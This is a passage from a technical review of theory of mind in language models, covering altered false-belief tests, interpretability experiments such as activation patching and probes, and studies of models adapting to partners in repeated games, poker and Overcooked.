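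Jason should normally open the box, because it is closer. He should walk to the basket only if he believes that the box contains only a fruit he dislikes and the basket contains one he likes. This is true of 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes, so a learner that always answered "box" would be right 85% of the time. GPT-4o passed the test of coherence because its predictions matched a model based on beliefs, desires and the effort of walking better than they matched the rule of always answering "box".

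In the second task, MovieWorld, a visitor to a film festival can choose a film that starts in 5 minutes or one that starts in 90. Each is an action film, a romance or a mixture, and lasts two hours, so the visitor cannot see both. Muchovej and colleagues designed the task to be logically equivalent to ContainerWorld, with waiting in place of walking and films in place of fruit. A learner with an abstract theory should give matching answers in both tasks.

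GPT-4o's predictions of actions in the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.48. When the researchers also gave it the action and asked it to infer the missing mental states, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs, 0.18 for desires, and 0.39 for both together.

The correlation for actions may make the agreement look weaker than it is, because most answers are the same. If GPT-4o gave definite answers and chose the nearer option 85% of the time in each task, a correlation of 0.48 would mean that its answers matched in about 87% of cases, compared with about 75% if they were unrelated.

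The two tasks may also not be fully equivalent. Someone who dislikes apples can take an orange from a mixed box, but someone who dislikes romance cannot watch only the action scenes in a mixed film. That person might sensibly wait 90 minutes for a pure action film, whereas the corresponding answer in ContainerWorld is to open the nearer box. This difference affects only a few combinations, but it is a reason to have people take the second task too.

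The consistency check does not rely on the two tasks being equivalent. If GPT-4o infers from someone's action that they like romance, it should predict the same action when told that they like romance. Muchovej and colleagues used two versions of this check. The stricter one applies Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's own predictions of actions. For a mental state *m*, an action *a* and the other known mental states *n*,

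P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) P(m).

The researchers compared GPT-4o's inferences with those it should have made according to this formula. The more lenient version of the test checked whether, by GPT-4o's own predictions, each inferred mental state would lead to the observed action. Many inferences, including wrong ones, could pass this check.

GPT-4o fell short of near-perfect agreement on both versions, in both tasks. Muchovej and colleagues conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated, which is too strong, because they could still be related while agreeing imperfectly. But a learner that used a single causal model for both prediction and inference should have shown much closer agreement.

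They tested only one model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, so their results do not describe current models. *SimpleToM* provides related evidence by comparing how well models infer what a character knows with how well they predict what the character will do. For several large models, including the somewhat newer GPT-5, accuracy was at least 30% lower when predicting actions than when inferring knowledge. In Mira's case, a model might correctly say that she has not heard about the coffee machine's move, then predict that she will go to the fourth floor.

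### People also fail altered tests

An altered test can show that a model lacks a theory of mind only if people, who have one, would pass it. Ullman assumed they would. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) checked this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* by giving altered false belief stories to 757 people. The GPT models did poorly, as in earlier studies, but people also failed half of the alterations.

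This weakens the argument that failing an altered test reveals mere pattern matching, but it does not show that people and models fail for the same reason. Strachan and colleagues point out that making a container transparent changes the physical scene as well as the character's knowledge. A person or a model might get the answer wrong by sticking to the familiar plot or by overlooking that the contents are visible. The question may also seem odd, as it does to children who fail the true belief control. If Anna reads a label that turns out not to matter, a reader may wonder why it is in the story.

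A fair test would compare people and models on the same questions and then apply the method of Pi and colleagues to both. If being told that Anna recognises the ice cream helped GPT-4 a great deal but did not help people, their errors would have different causes. Nickel and colleagues have no human results for their stories, which they name as a limitation, so it is hard to judge whether an accuracy of 24% on a question about "on" and "in" comes from a weakness in the models or in the question.

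### When tests leak into training data

A model may also pass a test because the stories, or others like them, were in its training data. Researchers usually deal with this by writing new stories. Strachan and colleagues wrote false belief stories with the same logic but different content, and all the models they tested still scored almost perfectly. The models therefore did not depend on remembering the exact wording, but they could still have learned the plot, which had not changed.

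Altered stories guard better against a memorised plot, but models can learn these as well. Ullman's examples have been online since 2023, which is why de Haan and colleagues wrote their own. Developers could also train a model on many examples of transparent containers, which Hu and colleagues call "training away". Familiarity can also lower a score, because a model trained on thousands of versions of the Sally and Anne story may find it harder to notice when the usual answer is wrong, as Claude did with the flower.

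When an alteration resembles a model's training data, a pass is little evidence of how the model will do with other alterations. A failure despite this leak is more informative, provided that people pass the test.

### Deciding whether evidence should change a belief

Most altered stories change whether a character sees an event. *MuSeToM*, a test by Chan, Chung and colleagues (November 2026), instead varies how good the character's evidence is. Noor believes that her cappuccino contains oat milk. If she tastes almond in the foam, she should change her mind. If she only notices a carton of almond milk nearby, the test's answer is that she should not, because the carton doesn't show what is in her cup. A model that has learned that people update their beliefs when they see something relevant will get the second case wrong.

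The test contains 2,415 such cues, for senses that include taste, smell and awareness of one's own body. The models could usually tell that a belief might change but were less good at identifying the new belief. They often concluded that a character's belief had changed because of a noticeable but inadequate clue. The top score was 86% on whether a belief should change and 75%, from a different model, on what the new belief should be. Three graduate students averaged 94% on both questions.

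Some of the gap may reflect different standards of evidence. The carton makes almond milk more likely, but the test's rules allow Noor to become less confident without changing her mind. A model that says her belief changes might understand the evidence but require less of it. Asking how probable Noor should consider each kind of milk would show whether the model has a lower standard or misunderstands the evidence. A classifier that saw only the text of the cues did better than chance, so some cues revealed the answer. But the researchers also tested two models without the story and Noor's earlier belief, and both did worse, so they had been using more than the cue.

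The newest models in *MuSeToM* date from early 2026. None of the studies described here tested a model released in the second half of the year, so they don't show whether the latest models still fail with transparent containers or over-react to a carton of almond milk. The October 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes frontier models' performance on theory of mind tests as brittle, but the evidence from altered tests comes from older models.

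## Experiments on the internal workings of language models

Two models can give the same answers to every altered story and still reach them in different ways. Causal interventions can reveal the difference.

### Replacing one attention head's output

For each token, a language model keeps a list of activations called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens to the streams of later ones, and the stream at the final token determines the next word.

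Sahin and colleagues test what one attention head contributes by replacing its output at the end of a story with its output from a matched story, such as one in which the character sees the move instead of missing it. They alter nothing else, so any change in the answer must come from the difference between the two outputs. The method can therefore show that the model uses the information in the head's output, which a probe cannot show.

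This method, called activation patching, can still mislead. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists its main risks. A patch may carry several related facts at once, or put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. Several circuits may do the same job, and an explanation may hold only for a narrow set of examples. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that the method is also slow, because a full search needs a separate run of the model for every component.

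### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues reduced the first of these risks by matching their stories closely. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has 1,920 attention heads in 48 layers, and repeated some of the experiments on Gemma-2-27B-it. The models did three tasks with the same structure:

- **Belief:** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue. The truck moves to Juniper Lane, either after she has left or while she watches. The question is where she would go to find it.
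- **Photograph:** Someone photographs the truck before or after it moves. The question is where the photograph shows it.
- **Code:** A Python program makes a list `a`, sets `b = a.copy()` or `b = a`, and then changes an item in `a`. The question is what `b` contains. A copy keeps the old item, while `b = a` just gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too.

In each task, something that represents the world either goes out of date, which the researchers call *divergence*, or stays current. They paired the prompts in three ways, shown here for the belief task.

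| What differs | Story that supplies the head's output | Story that receives it | Predicted shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence only | Juniper to Elm, Alice watches (answer: Elm) | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (answer: Elm) | Towards Juniper |
| Answer only | Juniper to Elm, Alice misses it (answer: Juniper) | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (answer: Elm) | Towards Juniper |
| Both | Elm to Juniper, Alice watches (answer: Juniper) | Elm to Juniper, Alice misses it (answer: Elm) | Towards Juniper |

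The first row is the most informative because Elm Avenue is the right answer to both stories, so a head that carried only the answer would have no effect. A head that carries the information that her belief is up to date should push the model towards Juniper Lane, which is wrong in both.

The researchers measured each head's effect with a mediation score:

s = [f′(c) − f′(t)] − [f(c) − f(t)].

Here *t* is the correct answer to the receiving story and *c* is the answer that the patch should favour. The functions f and f′ give the model's logits before and after the patch. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and an answer whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. If the logit for Elm Avenue is 8 higher than the logit for Juniper Lane before the patch and 5 higher after it, the head's score is 3.

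The heads that responded to divergence were largely separate from those that responded to the answer. The first group was mostly in layers 29 to 35, and the second was in layers 36 to 46. Across all 1,920 heads, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.21. Sahin and colleagues conclude that the earlier group detects whether a representation is out of date and the later group retrieves the answer.

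They then added each head's scores from the first two kinds of pair and compared the sum with its score in the third, where divergence and answer both change. The correlation was 0.98, compared with 0.81 for the divergence scores and 0.72 for the answer scores alone. In Gemma, the correlation for the sum was 0.99. The scores add only approximately, since the best fit for Qwen gave the answer scores a weight of 0.79 instead of 1. The result still suggests that the two kinds of information have nearly independent effects. However, the scores come from patching one head at a time, so they do not show what would happen if a whole group changed together.

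### Carrying a direction from one task to another

The divergence scores were also similar across tasks, with correlations of 0.76 between beliefs and photographs and 0.87 between beliefs and code. The same heads could still carry different information in each task. To check, the researchers chose 22 heads with large divergence effects in the belief task. For each head, they calculated a direction, the average difference between its outputs on outdated and up-to-date cases in one task. They then scaled this direction to the usual size of the difference in another task and added it to the head's output in that task.

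On belief stories, directions taken from photographs shifted the model's preference towards the other answer by 23.2 logits, compared with 20.9 for directions from beliefs and 15.6 for directions from code. These figures exclude the effect of random directions of the same size. Shuffling the directions among the heads reduced the effect to at most 1 logit. The table gives each effect as a share of the effect of the task's own directions.

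| Task tested | Belief directions | Photograph directions | Code directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The result for photographs is especially striking because the belief directions had an advantage: the researchers tested them on the same stories they had used to calculate them.

These results are evidence against pure memorisation. A model that had memorised Sally and Anne stories might recognise a character who leaves the room, but a Python list doesn't contain these story elements. The results are also evidence against machinery that serves only beliefs, because directions from photographs affect belief answers. But the lower percentages in the table suggest that the model also uses information specific to each task.

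A large shift in logits does not always change the model's answer. In a separate experiment, the researchers edited the residual stream just before most of the retrieval heads by subtracting the average difference between false belief and true belief stories. This moved the heads' attention from the truck's old location to its new one. The model's preference shifted by 13.5 logits on average, but its answer changed in only 5% of false belief stories. The opposite edit to true belief stories shifted the preference by 5.4 logits and changed 31% of the answers.

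The change in attention explains only part of these shifts. Restoring the retrieval heads' original queries, which determine where a head attends, undid 21% of the shift on false belief stories and 58% on true belief stories. Doing the same to other heads undid 5% and 7%, respectively. The divergence signal must therefore also affect the answer in other ways.

The outdated answer in the stories is also always the place mentioned first, so a "divergence" head might only be tracking which place came first. Sahin and colleagues ruled this out for code by writing pairs of programs in which the correct answer appears at the same position. The heads' effects remained about 90% to 99% as large. The belief stories had no such control. The 192 passages that Trott and colleagues wrote would provide one, because they vary which place comes first and last.

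Sahin and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model uses a very abstract template that covers all three tasks, or that belief-specific circuits exist that their method did not find. They used only three story templates, and no character in them received more than one update or held a belief about someone else's belief.

### Lookbacks and the problem of whose belief it is

When a story has several characters, a model must detect that a belief is out of date and also connect each belief to the right person. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studies how models make this connection, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person could not know.

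The researchers propose that the model labels each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second, and stores the labels for Carla and her container alongside "coffee". When a question mentions Carla and her container, the model copies their labels to the final token and uses them to retrieve the matching drink's label, "second". This step is called the *binding lookback*. The *answer lookback* then uses the drink's label to retrieve the word "coffee".

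Patching can show whether activations contain the answer word itself or a label for it. Suppose the answer to the original story is "coffee", the second drink mentioned, and the answer to a matched story is "tea", the first drink mentioned. A researcher copies activations from the end of the matched story into the original. When the copied activations come from layers after 56, the model answers "tea", so they contain the word itself. When they come from layers between 34 and 52, the model answers "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but the right answer to neither. The activations at those layers must therefore represent something like "the first drink".

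Other stories state whether one character can observe the other's actions. Prakash and colleagues patched in activations from a version where the character could see, which changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Patching the sentence about seeing worked in layers 10 to 23, and patching the question worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, only patching both worked. This would be expected if the model matched a label in the question with a label in the sentence, since changing only one would break the match.

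The lookback and divergence accounts fit together fairly well. Sahin and colleagues suggest that the divergence signal determines whether the model retrieves the old value or the current one, and that a lookback then fetches it. But no experiment has shown the two working together. The lookback labels identify particular characters, whereas nothing in the food truck experiment shows that the divergence signal is tied to Alice. Because that experiment had only two possible answers, the signal could even be a simple bias towards the older one. Stories with three locations, or with two characters who hold different beliefs about the same object, would help to distinguish these possibilities. A signal not tied to a character could also explain why OLMo 2 13B attributed David's mistake to Marta, though nobody has shown that it does.

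In the main lookback stories, Bob and Carla handle different containers, so the stories test whether the model can track a character's ignorance, not a false belief. Prakash and colleagues report that the lookback mechanism also appears in BigToM, a set of stories that does include false beliefs. They analysed only cases where the model answered correctly, so their results do not explain why it fails.

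### Earlier evidence from probes and sparse parameters

Before these patching studies, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for beliefs with linear probes. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct a BigToM story followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." For each attention head, one probe predicted whether the main character would think the statement was true, and another predicted whether it was true in the story's world, which the researchers treat as the model's own belief. Probes on many heads could predict what was true in the story, but only those on a small group of heads in the middle layers predicted the character's belief with more than 80% accuracy.

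Zhu and colleagues then steered the model along the directions their probes had found. Steering it towards "true for the character" had almost no effect. Steering it towards "true for the character and false in the world" raised accuracy on false beliefs from 33% to 66%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. The share of scenarios where the model got both versions right rose from 31% to 58%. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of steering raised false belief accuracy from 47% to 74% and lowered true belief accuracy from 73% to 63%. The share with both right barely moved, from 37% to 38%, so steering this model mostly exchanged one kind of error for another, much as the "think" direction did in OLMo 2.

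The later work suggests that the effective direction may represent a general mismatch rather than the character's belief, because a statement that is true for the character but false in the world involves both. Applying the direction to stories about outdated photographs would test this. If it also shifted the answers to those stories, the title's claim that models represent the "beliefs of self and others" would be too specific.

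In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed a model's weights instead of its activations. They estimated how strongly each weight affects performance on belief tasks, excluded the weights that matter most for language in general, and set the most sensitive of the remaining weights to an average value. Changing as little as 0.001% of the weights this way lowered scores, while random changes did not. In Llama 3 8B, average accuracy on Kosinski's tasks fell from 62% to 49%.

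Altering these weights also made most of the models worse at repeating a passage of text and at answering general knowledge questions, so the weights are not specific to beliefs. Wu and colleagues trace the damage to rotary position embedding, a method that many models use to encode the distance between tokens. Jamba, which does not use this method, improved slightly after the change, from an average of 62% to 63%.

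The size of the effect is also uncertain. For each model, the researchers tried changing up to 25 different proportions of the weights and reported the one that lowered the belief scores most, which exaggerates the typical damage. The change did not always harm false belief answers. It made the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B more likely to treat the character as mistaken, so the model's score rose from 88% to 96% on one kind of false belief question but fell from 41% to 17% when the character could see inside the container.

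In a release from Stevens Institute of Technology, one of the researchers says models use patterns for tracking word positions "to form internal 'beliefs'". The evidence supports the weaker claim that a model needs to track positions to answer belief questions, as it does to copy a sentence, but does not show where any belief is stored. The weaker claim agrees with the lookback account, in which order matters a great deal, and with the finding that belief answers depend on general-purpose parts of the model.

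### Whether a general mechanism rules out understanding

A model that handles Alice's belief with the same attention heads as a Python list may seem to have no real understanding of beliefs. Brain research appears to support this, because people seem to have regions that specialise in thinking about minds. The standard experiment compares brain activity when people read about false beliefs with activity when they read about outdated photographs. *Re-imaging the intentional stance* and *Taking common ground into account* both found more activity for beliefs in the left and right temporoparietal junctions, the precuneus and the medial prefrontal cortex.

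Sahin and colleagues also describe evidence that activity in the right temporoparietal junction reflects what another person believes, whether or not the belief is true. By contrast, the divergence heads they describe encode whether a belief is out of date but not what the belief is. This difference is a reason to doubt that the model meets the standard Hu and colleagues favour, which is using the same computation as people.

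Sahin and colleagues looked for what the two tasks have in common, while the brain studies measured how they differ, so both sets of findings could be right about the same kind of system. The brain studies subtracted the activity for photographs from the activity for beliefs, which removes whatever the tasks share. If the brain had a general mismatch detector that was equally active in both tasks, the subtraction would hide it.

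Researchers also dispute how specialised these regions are. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* notes that researchers have linked the temporoparietal junction to non-mental perspectives as well as mental ones. It also describes a study in which the medial prefrontal cortex responded as much to stories about a person's appearance as to stories about their thoughts.

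Even if people have dedicated machinery, understanding does not have to depend on it. Someone who uses the same arithmetic for a restaurant bill and a football score can understand both. The working criterion is that understanding carries over to new situations, and a model of Alice built entirely from general parts could meet it if it combined those parts correctly when the situation changed.

Some of the parts must also be specific to each task. Detecting the mismatch requires knowledge that a woman who drives away misses what happens next, that a photograph does not update itself, and that `a.copy()` creates a separate list. Sahin and colleagues patched heads only at the final token, and the model may already have used this knowledge by then. Patching the tokens that describe what Alice sees would be a way to search for any knowledge about seeing and believing that their experiment missed.

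### Patching across training

Most of these experiments used finished models. Sahin and colleagues do not address whether the divergence heads form in pretraining or later, and Zhu and colleagues leave the development of belief representations to future work. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) come closest to repeating such an experiment across training checkpoints. In *Mechanist*, they built a system of AI agents that designs and runs experiments on other models.

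Each prompt gave Pythia-1B a fact that it usually knew, together with someone's contrary belief. For example, a prompt might include James's belief that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model then completed a sentence about either where James thinks the final is or where it actually is. Setting the output of one attention head to zero cut accuracy on questions about belief from 86% to 34%, with much less effect on questions about reality. Setting three other heads to zero cut accuracy on questions about reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on questions about belief to 100%.

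The system repeated the test at checkpoints from 2,000 to 143,000 training steps. The model could report James's belief well by step 2,000, but learned more gradually to ignore that belief when asked about reality. As each ability improved, removing its attention heads impaired it more. Wang and colleagues conclude that these "belief heads" form as the abilities develop.

But the prompts state James's belief, so the model can answer by copying. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies whatever followed it. Here, it would find the earlier "held in" and copy "Los Angeles". The first head could belong to such a circuit, and the other three could suppress the copied answer when the question is about reality. That would explain why removing them made the model perfect at reporting what James thinks. Adding a second person with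 a different belief would be a good control, because the model would then have to choose between two places to copy.

The Pythia result is also weak evidence about how models infer beliefs. Rivière and colleagues found that Pythia models of every size stayed at chance on the false belief passages, so there was no success for a head in Pythia-1B to explain. There is some evidence about how a more general ingredient, connecting variables with their values, develops. Prakash and colleagues cite a study of a transformer trained on symbolic programs, which learned to do this in three phases, starting with shallow shortcuts and ending with a systematic method.

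The missing experiment is to patch the belief, photograph and code tasks at successive checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B or 13B, which do learn to respond to what a character saw. If the divergence heads worked for photographs and code long before they worked for beliefs, the model probably learned a general mechanism first and then applied it to people. If they worked for beliefs first, the general mechanism might have developed from stories about people. Early checkpoints would be hard to study because patching is most informative on prompts that a model answers correctly, and they would answer few correctly.

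## Tests in which a model must act on its prediction

In a belief test, the model only has to predict where Sally will look. An agent that works with others must also choose its own action, and a correct prediction helps only if it changes that choice. Researchers test whether language models act on their predictions by having them play repeated games, in which a bad choice loses points.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call the ability to predict another agent's behaviour *literal theory of mind*, and the ability to adapt to that agent *functional theory of mind*. They argue that most tests for language models measure only literal theory of mind. A person who predicts a partner's behaviour correctly will usually act on the prediction, but a language model may not. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this a "knowing-doing gap".

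### A partner who always plays rock

Suppose a model plays 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who always plays rock. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The model soon learns to predict rock and is right in 97 rounds. It could earn close to 100 points by playing paper, but it plays all three moves equally often. Its wins and losses cancel out, and it finishes with about 0.

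Riemer and colleagues measure literal theory of mind by the accuracy of the model's predictions, and functional theory of mind by its regret per round, which is about 1 point in the example. They also calculate the regret of an imaginary player who always makes the best reply to the model's predictions. This player would lose 1 or 2 points on each of the three wrong predictions, so its regret would be only about 0.045 per round. Bad predictions therefore cannot explain the model's high regret.

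The real results were much like this. The table gives averages over 100-round games against partners who always made the same move.

| Learner | Correct predictions | Regret of best reply to its predictions | Regret of its actual play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
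| Simple tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Playing the three moves equally often is the game's Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can exploit it. But a model that plays this way cannot exploit an opponent as predictable as this one.

The tabular learner started without knowing the payoffs. It recorded how well each move had worked after each combination of previous moves, and it predicted its partner's next move from a separate count of the partner's past moves. Like Mira's trip-counter, it had no insight into its partner, yet it adapted better than most of the language models. Riemer and colleagues accept this, since their definition of functional theory of mind does not require an explicit model of the partner. Low regret is therefore not evidence of a model that would carry over to new situations.

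### Why good predictions did not lead to good play

Part of the gap comes from how the researchers asked for predictions. They gave the model a list of past rounds that stopped just before the partner's next move, and compared the probabilities of the possible continuations. After dozens of lines in which the partner plays rock, a model can get this right by continuing the text. They asked for the model's own move with a question. When they also asked for the prediction with a question, Mixtral's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%. Playing the best reply to these predictions would have given a regret of 0.61, compared with 0.88 for Mixtral's actual play in the same format, so a smaller gap remained.

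The researchers then put predictions directly into the prompt. Mixtral received its own prediction, which was right 92% of the time, and still had a regret of 0.64. They also told Llama 3 70B what its partner was about to do. Making the best use of this information would result in no regret, but Llama 3's regret was 0.24, three times that of the tabular learner. Instructions that emphasised maximising reward more strongly reduced it to 0.15.

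In that last condition, removing the record of past rounds raised the regret to 1.28, which is worse than random play. The prompt still contained the payoffs and the partner's next move, so the model had everything it needed to work out the best reply. The moves had neutral labels (J, F and B), so it could not rely on knowing that paper beats rock. When it had the record, it had probably been repeating whatever had worked before. These failures are evidence that the model had trouble choosing a reply, but we can infer little from them about whether it understood its partner.

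Riemer and colleagues also used the prisoner's dilemma, where regret is harder to interpret. Defecting is always the best reply to a partner who never varies, so a player can do well without predicting the partner's move. A model that cooperates with a cooperating partner earns 8 points per round when it could earn 10 by defecting. The 2-point difference counts as regret, although the model may understand the partner perfectly and prefer not to exploit it.

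The DeepSeek model in the table, trained on the reasoning of the larger DeepSeek R1, shows the opposite pattern. It played almost perfectly but predicted its partner correctly only 64% of the time. Repeating a winning move would produce this result without predicting the partner's moves. The model did much worse in rock, paper, scissors against a partner that always played the move that beats the model's previous one. Its regret rose to 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the tabular learner.

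### Taking turns

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had found a similar gap in GPT-4. They used the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 points and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the scores are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets any points. People often solve this by taking turns.

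GPT-4 played ten rounds as the football fan, with a partner that alternated between the two options. It chose football every time and averaged 5 points per round, whereas taking turns would have earned 8.5. When the researchers asked it to predict the partner's moves, it got the alternating pattern right from round 5 onwards, or from round 3 when it only watched the game.

Insisting on football could make sense if the partner might eventually give in, but this partner never did. When the prompt made GPT-4 predict the partner's move before choosing its own, it began alternating in round 5. In a test with 195 people, GPT-4 coordinated with them more often when prompted this way, and the people scored higher in the Battle of the Sexes. The prompt also let GPT-4 write some text before choosing, whereas it normally had to answer with a single token. Having it write about something irrelevant first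 would show how much the prediction itself contributed. Riemer and colleagues tried the same approach with open models and longer games, and it did not close the gap.

Models released after GPT-4 (2023) have had mixed results. In repeated games of the same kind, *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up coordinating almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Claude was already ahead in the first round, before it could have learned anything about its partner, so adaptation explains only part of its success.

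*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the play of GPT-5.4 mini with the best replies to its own stated beliefs. The best reply would have raised the model's expected payoff in only 8.5% of trials in games with two actions, but in 28.1% of trials in games with three. For this model, the gap between stated beliefs and play has therefore nearly closed in the simplest games, but it is wider in slightly more complex ones.

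*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses probes to follow a model's belief about its opponent through its written reasoning. In most games, the model was more likely to choose the best action when it had identified the opponent correctly. This link was strongest when the best reply was to cooperate, because the model tended to defect when unsure. The model ended almost half of its rounds against Tit-for-Tat with the wrong belief about the opponent. Some of these errors may be unavoidable, since Tit-for-Tat behaves exactly like an unconditional cooperator until someone defects. The link between belief and action is only a correlation.

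### Notes on opponents at the poker table

Poker gives an agent more to learn about its opponents. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play Texas Hold'em against one another for 100 hands per session. They varied whether the agents could keep a file of notes between hands and whether the agents' instructions included advice on poker strategy. They ran five sessions of each of the four combinations.

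A language model scored the notes from 0 to 5. Notes scored 0 if they contained nothing about a particular opponent, 1 for figures such as how often someone folds, 2 for a character trait such as "aggressive", and 3 for a prediction of what the opponent would do in a given situation. They scored 4 if the agent based a plan on its view of the opponent, and 5 if the agent considered what the opponent thought of it. GPT-4o rescored a sample of 127 sets of notes and gave the same score to about 80% of them.

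| Condition | Average highest level | Opening choices that match a cautious strategy | Hands with a bluff based on a view of the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and poker advice | 3.0 | 67% | 18.2% |
| Memory only | 2.8 | 68% | 11.6% |
| Poker advice only | 0 | 79% | 0% |
| Neither | 0 | 78% | 0% |

Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for behaviour that resembles theory of mind, and that knowledge of poker is not. But they measured this behaviour by scoring the agents' notes, and they did not let agents without memory write any. Those agents still had information about the game in their context, so they could have modelled their opponents without writing anything that could be scored. The instructions for agents without poker advice also told them to track their opponents, so their notes were not entirely spontaneous.

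Each condition had only five sessions, which makes all but large effects hard to detect. The two groups' note levels did not overlap, which gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest this test can produce with five sessions per group. The paper also reports that individual agents often reached level 5, which is hard to reconcile with an average highest level of 3.0.

The evidence from actual play is much weaker than the evidence from the notes. The researchers checked 56 descriptions of opponents against what those opponents did, and 55.4% were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the rest of the table, which is no better than chance (p = 0.50). Stronger descriptions did tend to be of opponents who differed more from the others (correlation 0.36). Agents changed their play about twice as much after first describing an opponent as agents without memory did at arbitrary points,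 but the before-and-after test was not significant (p = 0.26).

Agents with memory departed more often from a cautious strategy for opening hands, which is the clearest difference in play. Lin and Hou interpret this as exploiting particular opponents, but it could be a general change of style. The cautious strategy is also stricter than good play at a table of three. All the agents were copies of one model, so they may have had few stable differences to discover. Winnings can't show whether memory helped, because every agent at a table had the same access to it and one agent's gain was another's loss. Seating agents with and without memory at the same table would test this.

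### Learning to anticipate a partner's reasoning

ToM2Vec, which Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues (2026) introduced in *TOM2VEC*, trains a language model to anticipate what its partner is thinking. Two copies of Qwen3-8B play together, and the partner writes out its reasoning. The researchers take the partner's activations at ten points in this text. The learner, which sees only its own view of the game, has to produce ten vectors that match them. The loss is

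L = 1 − (1/10) Σ cos(**ẑ**ₖ, **z**ₖ),

where **ẑ**ₖ is the learner's *k*-th vector, **z**ₖ is the partner's, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. In use, the learner produces its ten vectors first, and they then influence its reasoning and action. Training includes no reward for doing well at the task, unlike the training of the recurrent agents in Overcooked.

ToM2Vec raised the average score in three Overcooked kitchens from 94.7 to 106.7. Telling an untrained model to think about its partner raised the score only to 96.4, and training the model to describe its partner's reasoning in words raised it to 97.6. A model told its partner's actual intention and next action scored 117.7, so ToM2Vec achieved about half of the possible gain from this information.

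In negotiations between several parties, the share that ended in a deal rose from 62% to 71%, and the learner's own score rose from 59.2 to 65.6. The increase in deals could be due to chance (p = 0.078), as could the difference from the 68% reached by a model told to think about its partner (p = 0.607).

The gains in Overcooked also appeared with partners that ToM2Vec had not trained with, based on average scores over the same three kitchens in a separate set of games.

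| Partner | Untrained Qwen3-8B | ToM2Vec |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7 | 106.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 167.3 | 184.7 |
| Gemma-4 | 80.7 | 89.0 |

Sivakumaran and colleagues take this as evidence of a general model of how partners reason. However, the gain is between 10% and 11% with every partner, and one would also expect such a similar gain across partners if training had only made the learner better at cooking.

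Direct questions about the partner give better evidence. Each question had six possible answers. ToM2Vec identified the partner's current subtask 62% of the time, up from 53% before training. Accuracy also rose from 55% to 64% on the partner's next action, and from 42% to 52% on what the partner thought the learner was trying to do. The learner therefore predicts its partner better after training, though this does not prove that better predictions caused the higher scores.

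The researchers also tested the model with incorrect partner information. They gave it vectors from the partner's real situation, from a different kitchen, or from a version of the partner whose goal was to sabotage the task, and measured how well it predicted the partner's true reasoning. Perplexity, which is lower when the text is less surprising to the model, was 1.41 with the correct vectors, 1.70 with those from the wrong kitchen and 1.61 with those from the saboteur. The correct vectors gave the lowest perplexity in 98.6% of cases.

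Vectors from the wrong kitchen contain wrong information about both the room and the partner, so the saboteur is the better comparison. That comparison shows that the vectors carry information about what the partner intends. But the test measures how well the model predicts text, not how many soups it delivers. A stronger test would measure the learner's score when it plays with corrupted vectors.

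### Estimating how deeply a partner reasons

A partner may also be trying to anticipate the learner, so the learner has to judge how far ahead the partner is thinking. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game in which two players each choose A or B and score 5 points only if their choices differ.

Suppose both players have just chosen A. A player at depth 0 does not think about its partner's reasoning and switches to B. A player at depth 1 expects this switch and stays with A. A player at depth 2 expects its partner to stay, so it switches. Players one level apart therefore coordinate at once by choosing different actions, while two players at depth 1 both keep choosing A forever. When agents built on Llama 3.3 70B saw only the previous round, every pair one level apart scored the maximum of 75 over 15 rounds,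 and every other pair scored 0. In Overcooked, pairs one level apart delivered a soup in 44 to 51 steps on average, compared with 84 to 100 for the others.

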